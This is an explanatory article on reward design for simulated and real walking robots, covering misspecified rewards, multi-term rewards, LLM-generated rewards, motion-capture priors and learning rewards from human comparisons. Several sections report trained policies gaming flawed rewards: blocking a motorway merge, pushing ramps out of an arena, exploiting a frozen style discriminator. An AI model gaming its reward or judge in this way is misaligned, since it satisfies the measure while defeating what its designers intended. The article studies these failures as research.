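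The final period also had to be long enough to make the robot stop at the target. Otherwise, the robot would jump or lean towards the target just before time ran out. The remaining fault was that each trained robot preferred to walk in a single direction and would turn round instead of stepping sideways or backwards.

### Do more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more?

The cartwheeling HalfCheetah suggests that better training can make a flawed reward more dangerous. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated environments: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards and paired each with a "true" reward for the intended objective. They then trained policies on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones, mainly varying the size of the neural networks. Depending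 on the environment, the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size. In one traffic task, for example, the policy controlled a car joining a busy motorway. The objective was to keep journeys short, but the flawed reward was for high average speed. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car was stuck.

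The flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases, so a designer who checked the formula against ordinary behaviour would probably have seen nothing wrong.

The type of flaw seems to matter. Putting too little weight on a relevant quantity lowered the true reward in one case out of four, while leaving one out or substituting a different quantity lowered it in three out of four. The ninth reward measured speed on only part of the road, and it also lowered the true reward. Nine cases are too few to support a general rule, but the results fit the robot cases, where the worst behaviour came from something the formula didn't measure.

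Making the policy more capable through longer training or finer control could also lower the true reward. With one Atari reward that put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks didn't lower the true reward, but longer training did, after a period in which the written and true rewards rose together. In the traffic environment, letting the policy control acceleration more finely lowered the true reward.

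The evidence for robots is indirect, because none of the environments contained a legged robot or an arm. The result also depends on accepting the researchers' choice of true reward. In the diabetes task, the flawed reward minimised medical risk while the true one minimised the patient's costs. Larger networks reduced the risk further by using more insulin, and some patients would call that an improvement. For four of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward did not fall as networks grew, so greater capability makes exploitation more likely but not inevitable.

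Sudden changes are hard to predict from a trend, so Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one; guessing would achieve 50%. Each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues later reused the traffic, epidemic and diabetes environments and had more success preventing bad policies, by penalising policies during training for differing too much from a trusted one.

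### The usual repair is to add terms

When designers see a fault, they usually add a term that penalises it. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles with a reward of nine terms. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, printed a longer version with fifteen terms, which they used as a baseline. Two terms define the task and the other thirteen concern style:

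| Terms, with their weights | What they encourage or suppress |
|---|---|
| Match the commanded speed (1) and turning rate (0.5) | The task itself |
| Vertical speed (−2), rolling and pitching (−0.05), tilt (−0.01) | Suppress bouncing, rocking and leaning |
| Torque (−0.00001), joint acceleration (−0.00000025), change of action (−0.01) | Suppress violent effort, jerks and vibration |
| Contact by parts other than the feet (−1), large contact forces (−1), ending the episode early (−0.5) | Suppress knocks to the legs, stamping and falls |
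| Joint angles beyond the lower limit (−10) or upper limit (−10), excess torque (−0.0002) | Suppress movements the motors and joints can't safely perform |
| Time each foot spends in the air (1) | Encourages long steps and suppresses shuffling |

The two task terms have a maximum and fall off smoothly. For speed, the term is

$$r_{\text{speed}} = e^{-\lVert v^\ast - v \rVert}$$

where v* is the commanded velocity and v the actual one. A robot that matches the command exactly earns 1, and a robot that is off by half a metre per second earns 0.61. Unlike Hopper's reward, this gives the robot no reason to go faster than asked.

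Escontrela and colleagues explain that most of the thirteen style terms penalise behaviour that appears when a reward is under-specified. When they trained a robot with the task terms alone, it moved by vibrating its legs at high speed. Most of the style terms therefore target faults that somebody has seen or expected. The largest weight is 40 million times the smallest, mainly because joint accelerations have such large values.

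Even a reward like this doesn't fully determine how the robot moves. With the nine-term version, Rudin and colleagues' robot always trotted, but it often dragged a leg or held its body unreasonably high or low. They removed these faults by adjusting the weights, and the resulting policy worked on the real robot.

The finished reward worked without changes on two similar robots, an older model of ANYmal and an ANYmal with an arm on its back, which added about 20% to the weight. The torque penalties were reduced for the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much as ANYmal. Cassie, a two-legged robot, would not walk until a reward for standing on one foot was added.

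Fixing one gap in a reward can also expose another. Dharna and colleagues describe simulated agents that played hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. At first the playing area had no edge, and the hiders won by picking up a wall and running away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and penalised leaving it. The hiders then learned to get rid of the seekers' climbing ramps by pushing them through the outer walls at just the right angle. The seekers learned to stand on boxes and surf to the hiders' shelter.

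In some tasks, designers can remove reward terms instead. Popov and colleagues found that they did not need shaping rewards if they changed where the arm started. They began each episode at a random point from a run by a controller that could already stack the bricks, so the arm was often close to success. Rewarding only the finished stack was then enough, and there was no lifting bonus for the arm to exploit. The arm learned to stack within a million time steps. This method requires a person or program to have done the task already.

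### Terms based on energy and momentum

A more principled approach is to find one physical quantity that accounts for many details of human or animal movement, and reward that. Energy is the obvious candidate. Saving energy can't be the whole reward, because standing still uses the least, but it can be used to rank gaits that cover the same distance. Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025), in *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, cite earlier work in which humanoids learned to swing their arms in opposition to their legs as a side effect of minimising energy, without a reward term for arm swing.

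Another candidate is angular momentum, the quantity of rotation in a moving body. Swinging one leg forward tends to twist a walker's body about its vertical axis, and an opposite swing of the arms cancels the twist. Lee, Jeon and Kim used this in *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) to train a 25-kilogram humanoid whose arms make up almost a quarter of its weight. They trained one policy for the legs and another for the arms. The arm policy received one reward for keeping the body's total angular momentum about the vertical axis close to what the commanded turn required, and another for damping rotation about the two horizontal axes.

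With the momentum reward, the robot learned to swing its arms out of phase with its legs. The researchers compared it over ten steps with a version whose arms were fixed and a version that could move its arms but had no momentum reward. The robot trained with the reward exerted the smallest peak twisting force on the ground. The version that moved its arms without the reward had higher peaks than the fixed-arm version and a wider spread of forces, so freedom to swing the arms was not enough to reduce the twisting.

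Peng and colleagues wrote a simpler momentum reward for the Unitree G1:

$$R = -L_{\text{total}}^2 - 0.4\,(L_{\text{left arm}} - L_{\text{right arm}})^2$$

Each L is angular momentum about the vertical axis. Suppose the legs and torso contribute 2 units. If each arm contributes −1, the total is 0 and so is the penalty. If the left arm contributes −2 and the right arm hangs still, the total is again 0, but the second term gives a penalty of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The first term penalizes a nonzero total, and the second penalizes a difference between the arms. The first term is much easier to justify from physics than the weight of 0.4 in the second.

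A single quantity also can't describe every gait, so Peng and colleagues switched some reward terms on and off depending on whether the robot was standing, walking or running. The robot earned a reward for a strong push-off and short ground contact only when running, while standing had its own terms for stillness and symmetry. Other terms favoured straight knees, because reinforcement learning often produces an overly crouched walk. Training began with slow walking, then added standing, and finally running at up to 4 metres per second. The robot learned all three in simulation. On the real machine, the researchers demonstrated standing, walking and the change from walking to standing.

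Physical reward terms can replace much of the guesswork, and they produced arm swing without anyone specifying the arm's path. But they reward what the movement achieves, such as balance or efficiency, so they produce natural-looking motion only to the extent that it is the best way for that particular body to achieve those things. A robot with heavy arms or unusual joints may balance best in a way that looks strange.

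### How people tune rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% designed rewards by trial and error. Most also said their rewards had led to unintended behaviour.

The researchers then studied how designers tune rewards by trial and error. In computer experiments on a small grid world, where an agent has to find both food and water, a reward that worked well with one learning algorithm could work badly with another, or with the same algorithm at different settings. The researchers call this overfitting. A designer who adjusts a reward until the robot behaves has tested it with only one algorithm, so the reward may fail when somebody improves the training. Experts also overfit their rewards when they were observed designing them for the same grid world.

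They also tended to grade each situation by how good it seemed, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. In Popov and colleagues' task, a designer might read 0.25 for a lifted brick as "a quarter as good as a finished stack". But holding the brick up for 100 steps earns 25, as much as keeping it stacked for 25 steps. Whether the grades produce the right behaviour depends on how long the robot can stay in each situation, which is easy to overlook when choosing the numbers.

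The grid world is much simpler than a robot, so the study doesn't show how large these effects are in a walking reward with fifteen terms. They now have more opportunity to occur, because a designer can try many versions of a reward in a day. Rudin and colleagues trained their policy in under 20 minutes, with 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel.

### Rewards written by language models

Once a training run takes minutes, a program can take over the trial and error. The best-known example is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues presented in 2023 and which uses the language model GPT-4. It works in a loop:

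1. The program gives the language model the simulator's source code and a short description of the task.
2. The language model writes 16 different reward functions as code.
3. The program trains a policy with each one.
4. A separate formula, called the fitness function, scores how well each policy does the task.
5. The program returns the best reward function to the language model, along with a record of how each term changed during training, and asks for improved versions.

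Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. In the main experiments, each search generated 80 reward functions over five rounds. Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale.

These results show that a language model can do much of the work of inventing reward terms and setting their weights. They don't show that it can close the reward specification gap, because the comparison used the fitness function, which people wrote, as its standard. The loop needs some standard outside the 16 rewards for choosing the best policy, because the rewards use different terms and scales, so policies' scores under their own rewards can't be compared.

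A fitness function can be too hard to learn from directly, such as one that rewards only a finished stack of bricks. Eureka finds another reward that is easier to learn from and leads to a high fitness score. This solves the problem of shaping, but anything missing from the fitness function is still missing, and picking the highest-scoring of 80 candidates favours whatever exploits the omission.

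In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, the fitness function for a running humanoid measured speed. In a second version, a person watched the robot and described in words what to change, and a language model revised the reward accordingly. The resulting gait was slower, so it scored worse on the fitness function, but 15 of 20 people who compared the two gaits preferred it.

Later systems have tried to improve the standard used to judge behaviour. The Reward Design Agent of Lee, Subramanian and colleagues compares behaviour with the written instruction, because a success check alone would accept a robot that throws a package when told to push it gently. To assess "gently" or "gracefully", the search needs a person, or a model trained to stand in for one, to look at the behaviour.

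## Can recorded motion replace the missing formula?

A designer who can't describe a graceful walk may still be able to show one. Motion capture records how a person or animal moves, and a reward function can then score how closely the robot's motion resembles the recording. The simplest method compares the robot with one recording, pose by pose. A more flexible method trains a neural network to distinguish recorded motion from the robot's. Both methods produce good walking and impressive acrobatics if a suitable recording exists.

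### Tracking a recording pose by pose

Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, trained simulated characters to copy short recordings. At each time step, the recording supplies a target pose. The policy also receives a number called the phase, which rises from 0 at the start of the recording to 1 at the end. Like the counter for the double backflip, the phase adds the missing information about timing to the state. The imitation reward is

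$$r_{\text{imitation}} = 0.65\,r_{\text{pose}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{velocity}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{hands, feet}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{centre of mass}}$$

Each term equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. For the pose, the term is

$$r_{\text{pose}} = e^{-2\sum_j \theta_j^2}$$

where θ_j is the angle in radians between joint j's orientation and the recorded one. If one joint is off by 0.5 radians (29 degrees) and the rest match, the term is 0.61.

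The recording contains poses but no forces, so the policy has to learn by trial and error which motor commands produce the motion. A backflip is hard to learn this way because a character that jumps and lands badly receives less reward than one that never jumps. The researchers therefore started each episode at a random moment in the recording. The character often began in mid-air, so it could learn to land before it learned to take off. They also ended the episode when the torso or head hit the ground. Both measures were critical for flips and kicks.

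The humanoid learned from 24 recordings, each less than five seconds long, including a cartwheel and a backflip. The researchers describe the results as nearly indistinguishable from the recordings when nothing disturbed the character. The hand-written reward for the Hopper backflip had failed to capture elegance, but the researchers didn't need a term for it here because the recorded backflip was already elegant.

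The tracking reward is still a hand-written formula with hand-chosen weights, and it treats every departure from the recording as an error. But in the animation study described earlier, distance from a recording was a poor guide to people's choices. A robot also has to depart from the recording to turn a corner or recover from a push. Peng and colleagues allowed for this by adding a task reward and letting the character match whichever of several recordings fitted best at each step. But with large collections, tracking systems often needed a separate planner to choose which recording to follow.

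### Learning a style from a collection

Adversarial motion priors, or *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021), eliminate the planner and replace the hand-written distance measure with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to distinguish recorded motion from the policy's own. The method is adversarial because the policy is trained to produce motion that the discriminator classifies as recorded.

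The discriminator D takes two successive states, s and s′, and outputs a score. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\big[(D(s,s')-1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[(D(s,s')+1)^2\big] + \frac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\big[\lVert\nabla D(s,s')\rVert^2\big]$$

where 𝔼 means an average. The first term pushes the scores of recorded motion towards 1, and the second pushes the scores of the policy's motion towards −1. The third, with w = 10, penalises scores that change steeply around the recorded motion. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training and the final motion had visible flaws.

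The style reward is

$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\big[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\big]$$

A score of D = 1 gives a reward of 1. A score of 0 gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and a score of −1 gives 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.

Suppose a movement makes up a share p of the recordings and a share q of the policy's behaviour. Without the third term, the loss is lowest when D = (p − q)/(p + q). If the movement is equally common in both, D is 0 and the reward is 0.75. If it is three times as common in the recordings, D is 0.5 and the reward rises to 0.94. If it is three times as common in the policy's behaviour, D is −0.5 and the reward drops to 0.44. The policy therefore earns more reward by producing more of the movements it has underused relative to the recordings, and it never has to match a particular recording at a particular moment. As the policy changes, the discriminator trains on its new behaviour and the scores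 change too.

The total reward adds the task and the style:

$$r = w_{\text{task}}\,r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{style}}\,r_{\text{style}}$$

Peng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5. For example, a step with a task reward of 0.6 and a discriminator score of 0 earns a total reward of 0.3 + 0.375 = 0.675.

In one experiment, the task reward was for moving in a given direction at a given speed, and the recordings contained about seven minutes of walking, jogging and running. The humanoid walked at 1 metre per second, jogged at about 2.5 and ran at about 4.5, without being told which gait to use. In another experiment, it learned to walk up to a target and punch it, although no recording showed both actions together.

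The choice of recordings can also limit how well the humanoid performs the task. When the researchers supplied only recordings of walking, it never ran and couldn't reach the higher speeds, and its average task score fell from 0.90 to 0.46. The collection of recordings is in effect part of the reward specification, and leaving out a movement can hurt performance as much as leaving a term out of a formula.

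AMP copies individual movements less exactly than tracking, which had the lower average pose error on 18 of 20 movements. On the front flip, the AMP policy learned to shuffle forwards instead, which avoided a fall. With a large and varied collection of movements, the policy may also imitate only a few of them, a failure known as mode collapse.

The discriminator's input also matters. When the researchers left out joint velocities, a character meant to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground. Two successive states, a thirtieth of a second apart, give little direct evidence of whether one stride matches the last, so a limp might be hard to detect. Some later versions supply a short history of poses instead, as described in *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026).

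### Three rewards for a robot dog

Escontrela and colleagues tested whether a motion prior could replace the long list of hand-written style terms used for walking robots. They used 4.5 seconds of data from a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot. They fitted the motion to the Unitree A1 by calculating joint angles that put its feet in corresponding places.

They then trained policies in simulation to follow commanded speeds under three rewards. The first had only the task terms, the second added the 13 hand-written style terms, and the third instead added the AMP style reward, with weights of 0.65 for style and 0.35 for the task. Training the AMP policy took 16 hours on one graphics processor and used about 4.2 years of simulated experience.

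The researchers compared efficiency using the cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed. A lower value means the robot uses less energy to carry its weight a given distance.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of transport** | | | | |
| No style reward | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Hand-written style terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
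| Motion prior | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| **Speed achieved (m/s)** | | | | |
| No style reward | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Hand-written style terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Motion prior | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |

Without a style reward, the robot learned a vibrating gait that exploited inaccuracies in the simulator, and the researchers considered it too violent to try on the real machine. Yet this policy came closest to the commanded speed at three of the four settings, so anyone who judged the policies by the task reward alone would have picked it.

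The policy trained with the motion prior used 21% to 32% less energy than the one trained with hand-written reward terms, but it was always 4% to 10% too slow. It also changed gait on its own, from a pace at 1 metre per second to a canter at 2. It worked on the real robot, including at speeds not in the dog's recordings.

Escontrela and colleagues attribute the savings to the efficient movement that dogs have evolved. That is plausible, but they tested only one set of hand-written weights, and a heavier penalty on effort might have narrowed the difference. The experiment is strong evidence that a few seconds of recorded motion can suppress odd behaviour that would otherwise take many terms to rule out. It is weaker evidence about appearance, because they didn't ask viewers which gait looked more natural.

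The designer still has to decide how much style matters relative to speed. The weights of 0.65 and 0.35 set that trade-off, and the recording doesn't determine what they should be.

### Recordings must exist and fit the body

Large collections of human motion are available, but motion data for other animals can be scarce, and for a robot with an unusual body there may be none. Peng and colleagues used animation made by artists to train a simulated Tyrannosaurus and a dragon to walk. This can work well, but it requires an animator who can produce a good walk for each body.

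A humanoid robot may be physically unable to reproduce even a perfect recording of a person's movement, because its legs differ from a person's in length, weight and strength. Peng and colleagues found that their discriminator still gave useful guidance, because it rewards resemblance without requiring an exact copy. But the study of robot dogs' spines suggested that viewers don't always want resemblance to a real animal.

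Some useful behaviour may also be absent from the recordings. In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to dodge balls using only recordings of running. On a scale from 0 to 1, AMP scored 0.23 on the task, slightly worse than the 0.28 achieved with no style reward. The researchers suspect that adversarial training became unstable because dodging differs so much from running. Their own method, which uses a different kind of motion prior, scored 0.73 with the same recordings, so the missing data did not make the task impossible.

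### Policies exploit a discriminator that stops learning

*ASE* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) warns that, in earlier work, policies trained against a fixed discriminator often exploited its quirks and moved unnaturally. This makes it risky to train one discriminator and reuse it as a permanent measure of style, even though that would be simpler than training a new one for every policy and would remove the need to keep the recordings.

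Mu and colleagues trained a policy and a discriminator together, then froze the discriminator and used it to train a new policy from scratch on the same task, reaching a target location in a particular style. A separate classifier judged whether the motion had the right style. Across 12 styles, its average accuracy was 0.96 for ordinary AMP and 0.21 with the frozen discriminator. In a style called "AeroPlane", the new policy did the task as well as before, scoring 0.87, but the classifier recognised the style 0% of the time.

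The frozen discriminator fails because it has learned only to separate the recordings from the motion of the policies it trained with. A new policy produces different motion, and the discriminator may wrongly give some of it a high score. In ordinary AMP, training soon corrects such a mistake, because the motion becomes an example with a target score of −1. A frozen discriminator is never corrected, so the policy learns to exploit the mistake. This is a case of distribution shift, and reward models trained on human comparisons can fail in the same way.

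A motion prior can be reused safely. ASE first trains a low-level policy to produce a range of natural movements, then trains a second policy to choose among them for each new task. It keeps the discriminator frozen during this second stage, but reports that the low-level policy restricts the character's movements enough to largely eliminate exploitation of the discriminator.

Mu and colleagues instead replaced the discriminator with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from data. The reward adds noise ε to a short stretch of the robot's motion and asks the network for its estimate ε̂ of that noise:

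$$r = e^{-w\,\lVert\hat{\varepsilon} - \varepsilon\rVert^2}$$

The estimate is more accurate for motion that resembles the recordings, so that motion receives a higher reward. Because the network trains on recordings with varying amounts of noise, it can give useful guidance even when the robot's motion differs noticeably from them. The researchers averaged the error over three noise levels to make the reward less erratic.

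With this model frozen, the average style accuracy was 0.96, the same as for AMP with a freshly trained discriminator, but for skipping it was 0.65 against AMP's 0.99. In one comparison, training a policy also took 11.5 hours instead of 6.2. Another neural network judged the style, so the accuracy figures don't directly measure what people would think of the motion.

A discriminator that keeps learning has the opposite problem early in training. The policy's first attempts look nothing like the recordings, so the discriminator can quickly learn to reject all of them, as *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) explains. If every attempt scores about −1, the style reward is close to 0 whatever the robot does, so it doesn't indicate which attempts were better.

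### Running and jumping

In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should weaken or remove the motion prior for highly dynamic gaits. They trained a two-legged robot with 12 joints to walk, goose-step, climb stairs, run and jump. They used a motion prior, AMP, for the first three gaits and left it out for running and jumping, which need large, explosive movements that the recordings might not contain. All five gaits worked on the real robot, with estimated success rates of 83% to 97%.

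The experiments don't show that running and jumping worked because the prior was left out. The paper compares the training curves of goose-stepping with AMP and jumping without it, but these are different tasks. For running, it says only that a strong prior would probably produce something like a fast walk. Its abstract states that selective use of the prior beat applying it to all five gaits, but the results give no figures for a policy trained with the prior on all five. The running policy's reward also included tracking a hand-written, wave-like pattern for the hips and knees, which gave it another source of style.

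Other work suggests that the choice of recordings matters more than how dynamic the gait is. The original AMP humanoid ran at about 4.5 metres per second and learned a backflip. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) reports that a Unitree G1 learned from three recordings to walk, run and get up after a fall, and that the policy controlled the real robot. One discriminator handled getting up, and another handled walking and running, using the running recording more often in training as the commanded speed increased. A designer with good recordings of running therefore has little reason to drop the prior before trying it. Wu and colleagues' advice makes sense if the recordings show only gentle movement.

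### Where recorded motion stands in 2026

Learning from recorded motion is now a leading approach to controlling humanoids. The older method, pose-by-pose tracking, began with copying one recording at a time and now includes general-purpose trackers trained on huge collections. *CyboRacket* (2026) cites a tracker that was trained on 100 million frames of motion and could reproduce a wide range of behaviour. Two well-known tracking systems, SONIC and BeyondMimic, were published in *Science Robotics* in 2026, according to the references in *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (2026).

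The shortage of recordings is also easing. *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tracker trained partly on human motion reconstructed from video, which is much easier to collect than motion capture. The reconstructions are imperfect, and accurate ones can be slow to compute. *MoViC* (2026), which aims to control a humanoid from live video, notes that one high-quality method produces only about 10 poses per second, too few for real-time control. Speed matters less when a designer prepares training data in advance.

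A general tracker still needs a source of motion to follow. *CyboRacket* points out that tracking alone doesn't solve racket sports, where the robot has to see the ball, predict its path and respond in time. Researchers are therefore trying to reuse a tracker's skills when there is no recording to follow, as in *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026). Adversarial priors also remain in use, often with a modified discriminator. A frozen generative model can instead propose movements for the robot to follow during training. *RuN* (2025) reports that this method produces more natural and stable motion than adversarial priors.

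### When to use comparisons instead

Recorded motion is the obvious place to start for an ordinary human walk on a humanoid. Recordings are plentiful, and they show how the whole body should move. A comparison between two clips of a robot identifies only the better one, so it takes many comparisons to convey as much information. Escontrela and colleagues needed 4.5 seconds of motion data, whereas OpenAI's Hopper needed about 900 human judgments to learn its backflip.

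No person or animal can demonstrate a backflip with Hopper's one-legged body. An artist could animate one, but people with no animation skill can say which of two attempts looks better. Comparisons also work better when the designer wants something other than faithful imitation, such as a robot dog that viewers find lively or a walk that looks right on a machine with heavy arms. The evaluator judges the robot's own movement, so nobody has to choose a recording in advance for it to resemble.

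The two methods can be combined. Recordings can supply the basic gait, and human comparisons can settle what the recordings leave open, such as how much speed to give up for a smoother step. None of these studies trained the same robot with each method separately and asked people to judge the results, so there is no direct measure of how much human effort each method takes to reach the same quality.

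## How does a robot learn a reward from comparisons between clips?

In preference-based learning, an evaluator watches two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. These choices are the training data for a reward model, a neural network that scores each step of the robot's behaviour. A policy then learns from those scores by ordinary reinforcement learning.

### From whole demonstrations to short clips

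In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to train small real robots without a simulator. The robot demonstrated a policy, and an expert, who didn't need to know how to do the task, ranked it against earlier ones. The program used these rankings to estimate how good each policy was. The estimate was a weighted sum of the time the robot spent in various sensor and motor states. The program then searched for a new policy that scored well on the estimate and differed from those already shown, and had the robot demonstrate it.

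The following year, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added active learning, in which the program chooses questions based on how informative the answers are likely to be. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli replaced whole demonstrations with pairs of short clips that began from the same state. They assumed that the expert had a target policy in mind and preferred whichever clip was closer to it. In their experiments, a program with a hand-designed target policy simulated the expert.

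Christiano and colleagues applied these ideas to neural networks in 2017. Their clips could start from different states, since a program can't easily put a complex robot into an arbitrary state. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the method of ranking whole demonstrations did, but used less than ten times as much human time.

### The training loop

The 2017 algorithm repeats five steps:

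1. **Act.** The policy controls the simulated robot, and the program records what happens.
2. **Select clips.** The program cuts pairs of equally long clips from the recordings. In the robot tasks they lasted 1.5 seconds, which is 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task.
3. **Ask.** The evaluator watches both clips and picks one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". The program discards the pairs that the evaluator can't judge.
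4. **Fit the reward model.** The program adjusts the network so that its scores predict the answers collected so far.
5. **Optimise the policy.** The reward model scores every step the robot takes, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to raise the total.

These steps run at the same time, so the policy keeps training while the evaluator compares clips. The evaluator sees less than 1% of the robot's behaviour, and the reward model scores the rest. This makes the method practical, because a policy may need millions of rewards and a person takes 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips.

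In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from a random policy and were collected before training began. The rate of requests for new comparisons then fell gradually, and after 2 million time steps it was half the original rate. Christiano and colleagues wanted a usable reward model from the start, but they also needed comparisons of the new behaviour that appeared as the policy improved. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the policy did much worse.

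### From two totals to a probability

The reward model gives each step a score r̂, based on the robot's observation o and action a at that step. Adding up the scores gives a total for each clip:

$$R_1 = \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1), \qquad R_2 = \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)$$

The evaluator never supplies totals, only choices. To learn from the choices, the program needs a rule that turns two totals into the probability of choosing clip 1. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a positive strength S and makes the probability of choosing an option equal to its share of the combined strength:

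$$P(\text{clip 1}) = \frac{S_1}{S_1 + S_2}$$

A clip's total can't serve as its strength, because it may be negative. The exponential function turns any number into a positive one, so the program sets S = e^R:

$$P(\text{clip 1}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by e^{R₁} gives the second form, which shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 0.5, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict the chance of a win.

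Suppose the reward model gives clip 1 a total of 2 and clip 2 a total of 1. Then

$$P(\text{clip 1}) = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 2.72} = 0.731$$

People also press the wrong key or lose concentration, even when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708.

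Whether people really choose according to the sum of some reward is a separate question, which a later section takes up.

### Fitting the reward model to the answers

A good reward model gives a high probability to the answers the evaluator actually gave. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the individual probabilities. Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so the program takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverses the sign so that lower is better. The result is the cross-entropy loss:

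$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\mu_1 \ln P(\text{clip 1}) + \mu_2 \ln P(\text{clip 2})\big]$$

Here μ₁ and μ₂ record the answer. They are 1 and 0 if the evaluator chose clip 1, 0 and 1 for clip 2, and ½ each for a tie. For the example with totals of 2 and 1, the loss is:

| Evaluator's answer | Basic formula | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | −ln 0.731 = 0.313 | −ln 0.708 = 0.345 |
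| Clip 2 | −ln 0.269 = 1.313 | −ln 0.292 = 1.231 |
| Tie | average of the two = 0.813 | average of the two = 0.788 |
| Can't tell | not counted | not counted |

Training changes the network's weights a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. Under the basic formula, each comparison pushes on the difference between the totals with a strength equal to the gap between the predicted probability and the answer. If the evaluator chose clip 1, the gap is 1 − 0.731 = 0.269, and the difference grows slightly. If the evaluator chose clip 2, the gap is 0.731, so the push is in the other direction and 2.7 times as strong. A tie pushes the totals closer together with a strength of 0.231.

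The allowance for random answers matters most when the reward model gives one clip a much higher total than the other. Suppose the gap is 10 points and the evaluator picks the lower-scoring clip by accident. The basic formula gives a loss of 10, and training to reduce that loss may distort the network's other scores. With the allowance, the predicted probability of any answer never falls below 0.05, so the loss can't exceed 3.

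No single answer shows which moment made a clip better. But the same network scores every step of every clip, and it can predict many answers only by giving higher scores to whatever tends to appear in the preferred clips. If the evaluator keeps rejecting clips in which the robot's torso drops, steps with a low torso get low scores.

A few hundred answers are so little data that a neural network could memorise them. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues kept about 37% of the answers out of each network's training data and checked its predictions on them. They also penalised large weights, and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on the held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers.

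### What comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose someone adds a constant c to the reward for every step. If each clip has k steps, both totals rise by kc, and the difference stays the same:

$$(R_1 + kc) - (R_2 + kc) = R_1 - R_2$$

In the example, adding 1 to the reward at each step of two 15-step clips changes their totals from 2 and 1 to 17 and 16. The predicted probability is still 0.731, so the loss is also the same. Comparisons of equally long clips therefore can't determine which constant is right, no matter how many the evaluator answers.

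Adding a constant to the reward at every step can still change the best policy if the robot's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. In Hopper, for example, falling ends the episode. If a learned reward averages −0.1 per step, then, ignoring discounting, a hopper that stays up for 1,000 steps gets −100 and one that falls after 10 steps gets −1, so the better policy is to fall at once. Adding 0.2 to every step gives a reward that fits the evaluator's answers equally well, but the totals become +100 and +1, so the better policy is to stay up.

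Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that when episodes can differ in length, even infinitely many comparisons generated by the Bradley-Terry formula may not identify a reward that leads to the correct optimal policy.

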